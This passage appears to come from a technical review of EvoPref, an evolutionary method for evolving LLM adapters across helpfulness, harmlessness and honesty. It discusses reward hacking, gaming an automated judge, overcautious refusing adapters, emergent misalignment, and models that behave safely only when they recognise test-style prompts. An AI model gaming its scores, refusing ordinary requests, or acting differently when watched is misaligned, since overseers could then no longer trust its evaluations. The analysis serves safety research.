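Moussa and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question. The trained model solved 74.8% of questions at least once, about the same as the 73.7% for MaxRL, the best of the other methods on this measure. But it found 9.1 different correct strategies per question, while MaxRL found 6.2. It also kept 62% of the untrained model's strategies, compared with 34–39% for the other training methods.

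On questions with two valid readings, EliteReplay covered both 27.0% of the time, compared with 14.2% for the best rival. The untrained model covered both 37.0% of the time, so even EliteReplay lost some variety. This test is closer to preference disagreement than most, because two people could mean different things by the same question. However, a query can be checked for correctness by running it, and there is no equivalent check for preferences.

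These two methods show that gradient training can preserve more variety when its objective rewards variety or its data are varied. Evolution is still useful in EliteReplay, but the method uses it to search for training examples and trains the weights with gradients.

### Trade-offs that weighted sums miss

Guo and colleagues argue that evolution explores trade-offs that rewarded soups can't reach. They do not test this, but part of the argument is sound. Take three adapters:

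| Adapter | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Q | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| R | 0.65 | 0.65 |

None of them dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front. If w is the weight on helpfulness and 1 − w is the weight on harmlessness, their weighted sums are:

- P: 0.9w + 0.5(1 − w) = 0.5 + 0.4w
- Q: 0.5w + 0.9(1 − w) = 0.9 − 0.4w
- R: 0.65

At w = 0.5, P and Q both score 0.70. P scores more than 0.70 when w is higher, and Q does when w is lower. R never scores highest at any w, so a developer who trains on weighted sums has no reason to choose it. NSGA-II could keep R because it ranks by dominance. Mathematicians call this part of the front concave because R lies inside the straight line from P to Q.

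But suppose the system flips a coin before each answer and uses P for heads and Q for tails. Its average scores are:

- Helpfulness: (0.90 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.70
- Harmlessness: (0.50 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.70

The coin flip has a higher average score than R on both objectives. More generally, if an adapter loses under every possible weighting, some random mixture of the other adapters has higher average scores on every objective. So finding R through evolution has no benefit if only average scores matter and the system may randomise.

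Panacea's main theorem relies on a similar idea. Zhong and colleagues prove that training on weighted sums recovers the whole front if the model can represent every possible distribution of answers and training finds the best model for each weighting. Such a model can imitate the coin flip by itself, so the front has no concave parts. Panacea describes these assumptions as easy to satisfy, but a low-rank adapter can represent only some distributions, so a real front could still have concave parts.

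A developer may still have good reasons to want R. If the system flips a coin for every answer, it may be blunt and permissive in one reply and cautious in the next. If it flips once per user, each user gets a consistent model, but half get the one that scores 0.50 on helpfulness and the other half get the one that scores 0.50 on harmlessness. With R, every user gets a model that scores 0.65 on both. A developer who requires every model to score at least 0.60 on both objectives can release only R.

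The same applies if a model is only as useful as its weaker score. P and Q are then each worth 0.50, and choosing between them by coin flip is still worth 0.50 on average, while R is worth 0.65. The coin flip improves the average of each score but does not produce a model that is good at both.

Even when R is worth finding, gradient training can search for it by replacing the weighted sum with Tchebycheff scoring, which rates a model by its largest weighted shortfall from a target. With a target of 1 on both objectives and equal weights, the largest shortfall is 0.50 for P and for Q but only 0.35 for R, so R scores best. Panacea can train with this rule, and HoE uses it for its routers. The advantage over weighted sums therefore comes from the scoring rule, and a method can have it without evolving a population.

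Li and colleagues also found that, in their tests, training on weighted sums often drifted to the edges of the front or became unstable, while Tchebycheff scoring kept the full range. The example suggests a possible reason, since a tiny change in the weighted sum's weight near w = 0.5 switches the best choice from P to Q, with nothing in between.

Guo and colleagues' claim about rewarded soups is even weaker, because soups average weights rather than scores, and a neural network's scores do not change linearly with its weights. If averaging P and Q produced a mediocre model with scores of 0.65 and 0.65, the soup would land exactly on R. Soups can miss good trade-offs, but they are not restricted to the parts of the front that weighted sums can find.

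It is also unclear how often real fronts have concave regions. Gu and colleagues plotted the scores of answers in HH-RLHF, which EvoPref also uses, and found no concave region in the front. To demonstrate the problem, they had to construct a subset that had one, and weighted sums then selected no training answers from that region. These scores are for individual answers, so the front for whole models could have a different shape. Li and colleagues also report fronts without concave regions.

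EvoPref's own archive could provide a test. Choosing between the two kinds of specialised adapter described earlier with equal probability would give average scores of at least 0.785 for helpfulness and 0.855 for harmlessness. The adapters that Guo and colleagues call balanced make up 38% of the archive, but the paper does not give their scores, so readers cannot tell whether they improve on random choice.

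### What evolution offers and what it costs

Evolution can use scores that have no gradient. This is a clear advantage over DPO, which needs preference pairs, but a smaller one over reinforcement learning. GRPO, for example, also needs only a number for each answer, because it takes the gradient of the model's own probabilities and not of the score. It can therefore train on the output of a yes-or-no safety classifier.

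Scores that depend on several outputs are harder to optimise with ordinary gradient training. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) compares a model's direct answer to a question with its separate answer about whether it knows. It uses evolution strategies because ordinary gradient training works on individual examples, whereas evolution can score the model's overall pattern of behaviour. However, reinforcement learning handled MoDA's bonus, which also depends on several outputs.

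Lower memory use is a more straightforward benefit. Backpropagation has to keep intermediate results from the forward pass, while evolution only has to generate answers. Guo and colleagues report peak memory of 24 gigabytes for EvoPref and 40 for DPO and ORPO. All three methods fit on their 80-gigabyte GPUs, but the difference could matter for larger models or cheaper hardware. Evolution can also run on models stored at reduced precision, as Korotyshova and colleagues did with a 32-billion-parameter model.

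Evolutionary search is easy to divide among GPUs because each one can test different candidates and send back little more than a score. ESSA took about 290 minutes to reach 76% accuracy with 8 GPUs and just under 80 minutes with 128. The search was less than four times as fast with 16 times as many GPUs, although Korotyshova and colleagues call the scaling nearly linear. Total compute rose from about 39 GPU-hours to about 170.

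A search may need fewer candidates as models grow. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, using 16 copies per step instead of 64 lowered the training score by 0.035 for a model with half a billion parameters, but by only 0.003 for one with 3 billion. This result comes from evolution strategies on a mathematics test, so it may not apply to a search that keeps its mutants.

EvoPref generates about 570,000 answers in one run, while DPO generates none because it learns from existing answers. Generating that many is practical with automatic graders. EvoPref's 48 GPU-hours come to about 15 minutes for each of the 187 adapters in the final archive, which is less GPU time per adapter than ParetoHqD uses.

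The large number of answers becomes a serious problem if people replace the automatic graders. Guo and colleagues suggest adding human feedback to the search. At 30 seconds per answer, grading the 410,000 responses to the 256-prompt batches would take about 3,400 hours. Researchers could not reuse those grades for another run, because new adapters write new answers, whereas DPO can use the same preference pairs any number of times. A search with human feedback would therefore need to have people grade only a small sample of answers and a reward model grade the rest.

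Evolution also leaves developers with choices after training, but so do most of its gradient rivals:

| Method | New training | What the developer stores | How a user gets a trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | One run per reward | One model or adapter per reward | Set the averaging weights |
| Panacea | One run | One adapter | Enter a weight for each objective |
| ParetoHqD | Two short runs per trade-off | One model per trade-off | Pick the closest model |
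| HoE | Routers only | Several adapters and routers | Enter a weight for each objective |
| MoDA | One run | One model | Pick a role, with no fixed meaning |
| EvoPref | One search | About 187 adapters | Pick an adapter |

Rewarded soups, Panacea and HoE let users move smoothly between trade-offs, while EvoPref and ParetoHqD offer a fixed set of options. A fixed set is better for a developer who wants to test exactly what users will get, because a continuous range has endless settings. But someone must test each option for safety before release.

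EvoPref's 187 adapters take less than a fifth as much space as the base model, so storage is not much of an obstacle. Serving them is harder. A developer with a single adapter can add BA to the base weights once and then run an ordinary model with no extra computation. With 187 adapters sharing a base model, the system has to keep the adapters separate and apply the right one to each request, even when it processes many requests together. The routers that Guo suggests would add further overhead, which neither version of EvoPref includes in its comparison with DPO.

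## Why a filled archive need not hold good or safe models

A filled cell in EvoPref's archive means that an adapter once received three scores in that cell's range. Those scores may be wrong, or right only for the batch of prompts that produced them. Some of an adapter's behaviour also doesn't affect its scores, and finding the few unsafe adapters among the 187 can take a lot of testing.

### Errors in the scores

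A reward model can be accurate on most answers and still mislead a search, because the search looks for whatever scores highest. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with three possible answers to a prompt. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature. Suppose only the third answer has that feature:

| Answer | Starting probability | True quality | Reward |
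|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reward model looks sound at first, because it ranks the two common answers correctly. But training multiplies each probability by e^(r/β), which gives:

| | Share of answer 3 | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| β = 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
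| β = 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

In over-optimisation, mild training improves the answers but strong training makes them worse than they were at the start, while the reward rises throughout. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how Gao, Schulman and Hilton found this in 2023, using a stronger reward model in place of people's judgement. It happened in reinforcement learning and when they sampled several answers and kept the one with the highest reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that DPO has a similar problem when it moves far from the starting model, so EvoPref's gradient-based rivals are also at risk.

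Selection can therefore exploit an error without any gradient. In the example, answer 3 is the highest-scoring of 10 sampled answers about 18% of the time, and of 100 sampled answers about 87% of the time. Evolution can exploit errors further because children inherit their parents' behaviour, so the search needs to find an error that raises the score only once. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a case in a system that mutates prompts instead of weights. One mutation raised the pass rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying vocabulary that the automated judge scored highly, but the system became no more precise at finding defects, which was its job.

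Scoring errors matter most among the highest-scoring answers. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) calculates that a reward model can misgrade most answers and still guide training well, provided it ranks the top 10% or so correctly. This is a problem for EvoPref because NSGA-II gives an infinite crowding distance to the adapters with the highest score on each objective. If an adapter has the top harmlessness score because of a classifier error, NSGA-II will favour it as a parent.

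Over-optimisation isn't inevitable. Wahi points out that a score that is wrong by the same amount for every answer still ranks the answers correctly, so selecting on it does no harm. EvoPref also searches only 1,600 candidates, and its HarmBench results improved along with the scores it selected on, so there is no sign of severe over-optimisation.

Some evidence suggests that evolution resists this kind of exploitation. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to give short answers, rewarding only length and not correctness. With a weak drift penalty or none, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. Evolution strategies never did, although they had no drift penalty and earned about as much reward. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this is because evolution strategies reward a whole neighbourhood of models, and an isolated model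 that exploits the reward usually has neighbours that score poorly. EvoPref would not get this protection, because it keeps individual mutants and never checks their neighbours.

### Do several objectives help?

Adding up several rewards can cause a failure even when each reward is valid. Suppose a model gets one point for a correct answer and one for a short answer. If it works through a problem at length, it is right 60% of the time and averages 0.6 points. A guess of a few words always earns the point for being short, even if it is never right, so training favours guessing.

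Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained on mathematics with equal weights for accuracy, format and length. Within five training steps, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, prove in a simplified model with two rewards that any rule treating them alike ends up favouring the easier one. In their experiments, a smaller weight on the easy reward delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

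NSGA-II doesn't add scores up, so it avoids part of this problem. The model that works at length and the model that guesses are each better on one objective, so neither dominates the other. The guesser therefore can't take over the whole population, but it also isn't removed. An adapter that refuses almost every request might score 0.99 for harmlessness and 0.10 for helpfulness. It would do badly on a weighted sum, but only an adapter with a harmlessness score of at least 0.99 can dominate it, and it fills a cell that useful adapters are unlikely to occupy. Using several objectives therefore makes it harder for a single error to ruin every adapter, but it also creates more cells where errors can persist. Li and colleagues make the related point that being on the Pareto front of the measured rewards is not enough, because the true goal may not be one of them.

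To fix this, they give credit for the easy reward only when the answer is correct. On Qwen3-4B, this raised the share of problems solved within four attempts from 22.0% to 58.1%, and the answers were still 44% shorter than after training on correctness alone. An archive could similarly require a minimum score on every objective before an adapter can enter, which would keep out the adapter that refuses everything.

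An adapter whose high scores are mistakes could still enter the archive. For such adapters, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends testing the finished model with human judgements not used in training, adversarial prompts and safety tests. Averaging several reward models also helps, but Li and colleagues note that such models share some errors. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less.

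### Lucky survivors

Even a perfect grader gives noisy scores when it sees only a sample of answers. If an adapter answers 90% of all prompts harmlessly, its score on 256 random prompts has a standard error of:

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 256) ≈ 0.019, or 1.9 points

About 95% of the time, it will score between 86% and 94%. All 32 adapters in a generation answer the same new batch of prompts, so an easy batch raises all their scores and barely changes their ranking. But the archive compares adapters from different generations, and EvoPref does not re-test stored adapters. An adapter that scored well on an easy batch can keep its cell for the rest of the search, because a better adapter tested on a harder batch may not dominate it.

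An adapter can also land in the wrong cell by luck. If its true harmlessness rate is 88%, it has about a 16% chance of scoring above 90% and entering the next band. Near-copies of one adapter can end up in several cells this way.

The honesty score uses the same 100 questions every time, so no adapter gets an easier set, but the search can gradually adapt to those questions.

Researchers who evolve robot controllers have studied this as "uncertain quality-diversity". Flageat and Cully (2023), in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, treat a solution's quality and behaviour as distributions instead of fixed values. To check a finished archive, they evaluate each member 512 more times and use the median results to place it in an empty grid. When several members fall in the same cell, only the best is kept, so the corrected archive can have far fewer filled cells than the original.

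On a simulated walking robot, the corrected archive from MAP-Elites was worse than one filled with random solutions. MAP-Elites had generated variants of its best solutions until some earned a place through lucky evaluations. It also tends to keep solutions that behave inconsistently, because they have more chances to land in an empty cell. Inconsistent adapters would defeat the purpose of offering a choice, because the one selected might not behave as the archive recorded.

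In Flageat and Cully's experiments, storing solutions first and re-testing them later was a better remedy than testing every candidate many times before storing it. Repeated testing before storage sometimes did no better than plain MAP-Elites. It leaves fewer tests for new candidates, and it throws out unreliable early solutions that could have led to good ones. One method of re-testing after storage covers the whole archive in every generation. This would be impractical for EvoPref, which now tests 32 adapters per generation and would have to re-test up to 187.

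Flageat, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Extract-QD Framework*, propose a cheaper version:

1. Spend 75% of each generation's evaluations on new candidates.
2. Spend the other 25% on archive members, mostly those that rank highest in their cells. Take them out of the archive first.
3. Combine each member's new results with its old ones, and put it in whichever cell it now belongs to.
4. Keep up to eight candidates per cell, so that another can take over if the best one moves away.

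This method matched or beat the best of five other methods on every robot task tested. In a second experiment, it was added to an existing algorithm, which then created 96 new solutions per generation instead of 128. The final archives were better on all three tasks with the same total number of evaluations.

In EvoPref, the same rule would re-test eight adapters per generation, or 400 over a run. Spread evenly, that is about two re-tests for each of the 187 final adapters. The run would then test 1,200 new candidates instead of 1,600. Scoring an adapter on three batches of prompts instead of one would cut the standard error from 1.9 points to 1.1. Guo and colleagues know this research and periodically re-test stored solutions in QD-LLM, but EvoPref describes no such step.

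A developer could also keep the search unchanged and re-test the final archive on one new batch, which would take 5.6 GPU-hours at about 108 seconds per adapter. The new scores have to replace the old ones, because averaging the two would keep part of the luck that got each adapter into the archive.

Re-testing shows which adapters are inconsistent but doesn't make them more consistent. *Don't Bet on Luck Alone* (2023) evolves each archive member further until its behaviour varies less. Flageat and colleagues note that this takes at least ten times as many evaluations as other methods, which would require a lot of compute for language models.

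### The cost of testing a whole set

If users can choose any adapter in a set, the set is only as safe as its worst member, because someone who wants a harmful answer can try all 187. If each adapter had an independent 1% chance of a serious flaw, there would be an 85% chance that at least one had it. The true chance would be lower, because related adapters share many of their flaws.

Suppose a developer wants to show that a model fails on fewer than 0.1% of prompts. If its true failure rate is p, the chance that it passes n independent prompts without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, a model with a failure rate of 0.1% should have at most a 5% chance of passing:

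0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

About 3,000 prompts are enough for one model. They are not enough for each of 187. If every adapter had a failure rate of exactly 0.1%, about nine would pass by luck. To be 95% confident about all of them together, the developer can divide the 5% by 187:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05 / 187, so n ≥ ln(3,740) / 0.0010005 ≈ 8,223

| Adapters on offer | Prompts for each | Answers in total |
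|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,995 | 3,000 |
| 10 | 5,296 | 53,000 |
| 28 | 6,325 | 177,000 |
| 187 | 8,223 | 1.54 million |

The number of prompts per adapter grows slowly, so most of the work comes from having many adapters. At the speed of EvoPref's search, 1.54 million answers would take about 130 GPU-hours, nearly three times as long as the search itself. People would need about 12,800 hours to grade them at 30 seconds each.

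The developer may need less testing than this. All the adapters can answer the same 8,223 prompts, because dividing the 5% in this way works even when their results are related. The developer can also drop an adapter at its first failure, so one that fails on 5% of prompts would be dropped after about 20 prompts on average. But a good adapter could be dropped too. One with a failure rate of 0.01%, a tenth of the permitted rate, still has a 56% chance of failing at least once in 8,223 prompts. To keep most adapters this good, the test would have to allow a few failures, which would require more prompts.

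The calculation also makes some strong assumptions:

- **The grader catches every failure.** If it misses half of them, passing the test shows only that the true rate is below 0.2%.
- **The prompts are independent.** A thousand rewordings of one question reveal little more than the question itself.
- **The prompts resemble real use.** This is the hardest condition to meet, because users change what they ask, and some of them look for weaknesses on purpose.

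A router makes the last condition even harder to meet. If it sends risky questions to the cautious adapter, that adapter needs to be tested on risky questions rather than on a sample of all user questions.

With a fixed router, the developer could instead test the whole system as if it were one model, using about 3,000 prompts. But this would bound only the average failure rate. The system could pass even if an adapter that handles 0.5% of requests fails on 10% of them, because those failures add just 0.05 percentage points to the average.

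### Behaviour that no score measures

A model fine-tuned on harmful examples from one area can give harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. In the best-known case, Betley and colleagues trained on code with hidden security flaws. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) repeated this kind of training on Qwen2.5-32B and found that LoRA adapters produced broad misalignment while full fine-tuning did not. Training fewer parameters therefore does not by itself make adapters safer. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), which examines how robust the effect is, describes an earlier setup in which a rank-1 adapter was enough to produce it. EvoPref's adapters have a higher rank, 16.

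None of this shows that EvoPref produces misaligned adapters. It doesn't train on harmful examples, and its harmlessness score would probably drop if an adapter became hostile in ordinary conversation. But the search would not penalise harmful changes that its three scores don't measure, such as a mutation that made an adapter write less secure code.

The effect can also be easy to miss. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe it as broad but uneven, so a model can look fine on some test questions and bad on others. They also found that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning helps predict how badly it will answer that question afterwards. This might help developers choose test questions.

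A developer could also look inside the models. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examined three separately trained adapters for a 3-billion-parameter model. Three of the five attention heads most involved in the misalignment were the same in all of them. If the pattern holds more widely, a developer could check all 187 adapters for changes in those heads before running a full safety test. This would be a rough screen, because other kinds of misbehaviour may work differently.

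Evolution can also degrade abilities that it doesn't score. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on an arithmetic puzzle and tracked its score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning. The puzzle score levelled off after about 200 steps, but the HellaSwag score kept falling and ended about 10% below its best value. With GRPO, the HellaSwag score stayed stable. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* disputes that evolution generally does this. It reports that other abilities largely survive with suitable settings, and attributes the earlier result to overfitting on a small training set (Abdi and colleagues used 200 examples).

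EvoPref draws its prompts from a much larger dataset, which should help. But it keeps the random part of each mutation, so small losses could add up. Suppose each mutation moves some unmeasured ability up or down by one point at random. After 50 generations, a typical adapter would have moved by √50 ≈ 7 points, and the worst of 187 unrelated adapters would have lost about 19. Real mutations may do far less damage, and EvoPref's good MT-Bench score suggests that general ability survived in whatever Guo and colleagues tested. But the score doesn't show that it survived in every adapter in the archive. To check that, one could compare each adapter with the base model on a range of unrelated tasks.

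Finally, a model may behave differently in real use than when it detects signs that it is being tested. Selection could make this worse even if no adapter plans to deceive. EvoPref's safety scores come from prompts in HH-RLHF, which have a recognisable style. An adapter that responds safely only to prompts in that style gets the same score as one that responds safely everywhere, so selection does not favour the second. More test prompts of the same kind would not reveal the difference, so developers would need to test with prompts that resemble real use and keep monitoring the adapters after release.

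### Choosing a cautious adapter

A good reply to much of this is that a developer who cares most about safety can release one cautious adapter instead of the whole archive. Guo and colleagues pick EvoPref-Best, the adapter with the highest harmlessness score among those that are acceptably helpful. It gave safe answers to 93.8% of 500 adversarial prompts, compared with 89.7% for ORPO. That is about 31 unsafe answers instead of 51 or 52. The loss in quality looks small, since EvoPref-Best scores 7.53 on MT-Bench, 0.05 below ORPO.

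The safety figure probably overstates the model's safety somewhat, because the same classifier, Llama Guard 3, guided the choice of adapter and graded the test. The 4.8-point lead on HarmBench suggests that at least some of the caution is real. Neither test measures how often EvoPref-Best refuses harmless requests, which is the usual side effect of caution. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their safety-focused adapters may be less helpful with such requests.

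Releasing one adapter also requires much less testing. If the developer chooses it from the search scores and then tests it on new prompts, the calculation for a single model applies, and 3,000 prompts are enough. If it fails and the developer tries another, the second attempt has to count as part of the same test. But releasing only EvoPref-Best gives up the variety that was the reason for keeping an archive, and its safety results and the archive's 82.5% coverage can't be presented as properties of one product. A compromise would be to release three adapters, one helpful, one cautious and one balanced, which would need about 4,100 prompts each, or 12,300 answers in total.

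## Whether covering behaviours serves the people who differ

Suppose half of a chatbot's users want brief answers and half want long ones. An archive with both kinds of adapter could please everybody if the search keeps both kinds and each user gets the right one. EvoPref's scores don't ensure that the search keeps both, and neither version of EvoPref tests how to match users to adapters.

### A conflict that the score can't record

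Take three equally honest adapters that give brief, medium and long answers. The two groups rate their helpfulness from 0 to 1:

| Adapter | Rating from users who want brief answers | Rating from users who want long answers | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| Long | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

A reward model now learns helpfulness from everyone's choices together. Users split evenly between the brief and long adapters, and they split evenly on the other two pairs too. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an even split means a reward gap of zero, so all three adapters get the same helpfulness score. The long adapter then dominates the other two because it is 0.01 more harmless. EvoPref's archive would put all three in one cell and keep only the long adapter.

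Neither searching for longer nor averaging the ratings directly would help. The brief and long adapters both have an average rating of 0.55, so a front built on averages doesn't show which group each one suits.

If each group has its own helpfulness objective, the brief adapter scores (0.9, 0.2), the medium one (0.5, 0.5) and the long one (0.2, 0.9). None dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front. A length descriptor would also keep the brief adapter, but the developer would have to know in advance that length matters, whereas group objectives require knowing who prefers what.

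Giving each group its own objective becomes unwieldy as the number of groups grows. If scores on different objectives are independent, the probability that one adapter dominates another is 1 in 8 with three objectives and 1 in 4,096 with twelve (ten groups plus harmlessness and honesty). With twelve, nearly every adapter is on the Pareto front, so selection depends almost entirely on crowding distance, which is unreliable with that many objectives. Using a few broad groups is more practical.

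### What preference data record

EvoPref's prompts come from HH-RLHF, which can't supply group objectives. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, compare it with PRISM and with their own dataset, Community Alignment:

| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
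| Shows who made each comparison | No | Yes | Yes |
| Median comparisons per annotator | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |

Without names or codes for the annotators, the groups are hard to recover afterwards. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, see no hope of clustering users who are unlabelled and may each give only one comparison. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, note that infinitely many populations can produce the same percentages. Here are two:

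- **Population 1:** half rank brief > medium > long, and half rank long > medium > brief.
- **Population 2:** half rank medium > brief > long, and half rank long > brief > medium.

In both populations, people split 50/50 on every pair of answers. A menu of brief and long adapters gives everyone in population 1 their first choice, but does so for only half of population 2.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a partial remedy, distributional preference learning, which estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. On HH-RLHF, the method detected that the labels followed two different instructions. Developers can treat a wide range as a sign that a single score would hide conflicting preferences, but the range doesn't show who holds which preference.

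One adapter per country would miss much of the disagreement among the people who live there. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts and picked one of four answers to each. The researchers had chosen three of the answers to vary along a scale of values, either from traditional to secular or from emphasising security to emphasising self-expression. In every country people's average choices centred on the balanced answers, but a substantial share of people fell into each of the four combinations of values.

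The researchers also gave the prompts to 21 language models. In English, nearly all the models' average scores were on the secular and self-expressive side, and they matched only 41% of people's scores. Even that is lenient, because it counts anyone who scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring model on both scales. (In Hindi, some models shifted towards traditional and security-minded answers.)

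This affects the data as well as the models. When a model wrote four answers independently, at least one was traditional only 15% of the time on average, so an annotator who prefers traditional answers usually can't show it. More random sampling didn't reliably help, but asking the model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values" raised the figure to 60%. Models fine-tuned towards a chosen value on such data beat the original model about 70–90% of the time, while those fine-tuned on ordinary samples beat it roughly half the time.

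Random changes to an adapter's weights may vary the wording of answers more than the values they express, as random sampling does. A developer should therefore compare any evolved archive with the answers one model gives when asked for varied ones.

Community Alignment uses this method to generate its answers, and it would be a better starting point than HH-RLHF for group objectives. But it has only ten annotators per prompt. A 60/40 split among ten annotators has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, so developers can't distinguish it from an even split using a single prompt. They would have to combine many prompts to estimate what a group wants.

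### Who picks the adapter?

Letting users choose for themselves requires no guesses about them, but finding a favourite among 187 adapters by comparing two at a time takes 186 comparisons. If the adapters differed only along one scale, such as length, the user could halve the range with each comparison and finish in eight. Users also have to know what to look for. A student who has never heard of the Pell Grant has no reason to seek out the adapter that mentions it.

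The system could choose an adapter based on a user's profile, such as their age and country. Profiles are convenient, but they miss differences within a group. If 60% of one country's users want brief answers, choosing by country would give the other 40% answers of the wrong length. Halpern and colleagues add that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply.

A router could also choose an adapter based on the prompt, for example by sending medical questions to a cautious adapter and programming questions to a concise one. However, two people who want different kinds of answers can type the same question, and the router then has no more information about what each person wants than a single model does.

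To do better, a router needs information about the person. This can come from weights the user enters, as in HoE, or from the user's past choices. Suppose there are two equally large groups, and each choice indicates the user's group correctly 70% of the time, independently of the others. The majority of three choices then identifies the group correctly 78% of the time, and the majority of seven does so 87% of the time.

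Is 87% good enough? That depends on how Guo and colleagues counted their coverage of 82.5%. Two assumptions give a simple answer:

- **Any adapter counts.** A prompt cluster counts as covered if at least one adapter in the archive passes on it.
- **A wrong choice always fails.** If the router doesn't pick the right adapter for a covered cluster, the system fails on that cluster.

To match ORPO's 70.0%, the router must then be right with probability r, where:

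0.825 × r = 0.700, so r ≈ 0.85

Neither assumption is certain. If 82.5% is an average over the adapters, even a random choice would beat ORPO on average. The second assumption is probably too harsh, because related adapters often succeed on the same prompts. If a wrongly chosen adapter still passes with probability w, the break-even accuracy is (0.848 − w)/(1 − w):

| Chance that a wrong choice passes anyway | Router accuracy needed to match ORPO |
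|---|---|
| 0% | 85% |
| 50% | 70% |
| 70% | 49% |

The router's task could be hard or fairly easy, and Guo and colleagues give no figures that would show which. Switching adapters also slows the system by about 8%, according to Guo's estimate for the thesis version.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three ways for a system to accommodate people who disagree. An archive could help with each, but it lacks something in every case:

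| Kind | What the system does | What an archive still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Presents all the reasonable answers to a question | A definition of "reasonable", and a way to show or combine the answers |
| Steerable | Answers from a chosen perspective | Adapters with known perspectives, and a router |
| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as a given population would | A target population, and a weight for each adapter |

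Steerable pluralism fits an archive of adapters best, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classes personalisation as steerable pluralism. But users can only steer towards behaviours that adapters in the archive provide. EvoPref's objectives allow a choice between more helpfulness and more harmlessness, which is different from a choice between two political or religious views.

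To provide Overton pluralism, the system could send a question to several adapters and display their answers side by side. But EvoPref's search does not ensure that those answers include every reasonable view, and 187 answers would be too many to read. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains one small model to present several perspectives in a single answer. This avoids the extra summarising model that an earlier system, Modular Pluralism, needed to combine the outputs of its community-specific models.

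Distributional pluralism is the worst fit because an archive keeps one adapter per cell, regardless of how many people want that behaviour. If 90% of people want brief answers and 10% want long ones, sampling evenly from one brief and one long adapter gives long answers half the time. The shares of helpful, safe and balanced adapters in EvoPref's archive also don't reflect how many people prefer each type.

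The starting model matters here too. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers to opinion surveys with people's answers, using a distance that is zero when the two distributions are identical. For Llama 2 13B and US respondents, the distance was 0.37 before alignment and 0.53 after. EvoPref's starting model is instruction-tuned, so its answers may also have moved further from people's.

### Decisions that people share

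Letting each user choose an adapter works for preferences that affect only that user. It doesn't settle which adapters to offer, because someone may use a permissive one to harm others. It also doesn't help a city council that has to publish one notice for everybody.

Suppose the council can write a brief, medium or long notice, with the same ratings as before, and 60% of residents want a brief one. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of rules for combining such ratings, with a parameter that sets how much weight to give the people who are worst off. Three members of the family give:

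| Rule | Brief | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Geometric mean | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Lowest rating in any group | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The brief notice ranks first by average, and the medium one ranks first under the other two rules. All three notices are on the Pareto front, so an evolutionary search can offer them to the council but can't choose between them.

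Training a single model on pooled choices doesn't avoid the decision. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every preference-learning objective contains a rule for collective decisions, whether or not its designers thought of it that way. For ordinary reward models, that rule is close to the Borda count described earlier.

Even a developer who only wants the highest average satisfaction faces a limit. Gölz and colleagues assume that users choose between answers by a Bradley-Terry model of their own, with a sharpness t that sets how consistently they pick what they like better. They define a method's distortion as the best possible average satisfaction divided by what the method achieves, in the worst case. If each user gives only one comparison, then for every method:

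distortion ≥ (t/2) × (1 + e^(−t)) / (1 − e^(−t))

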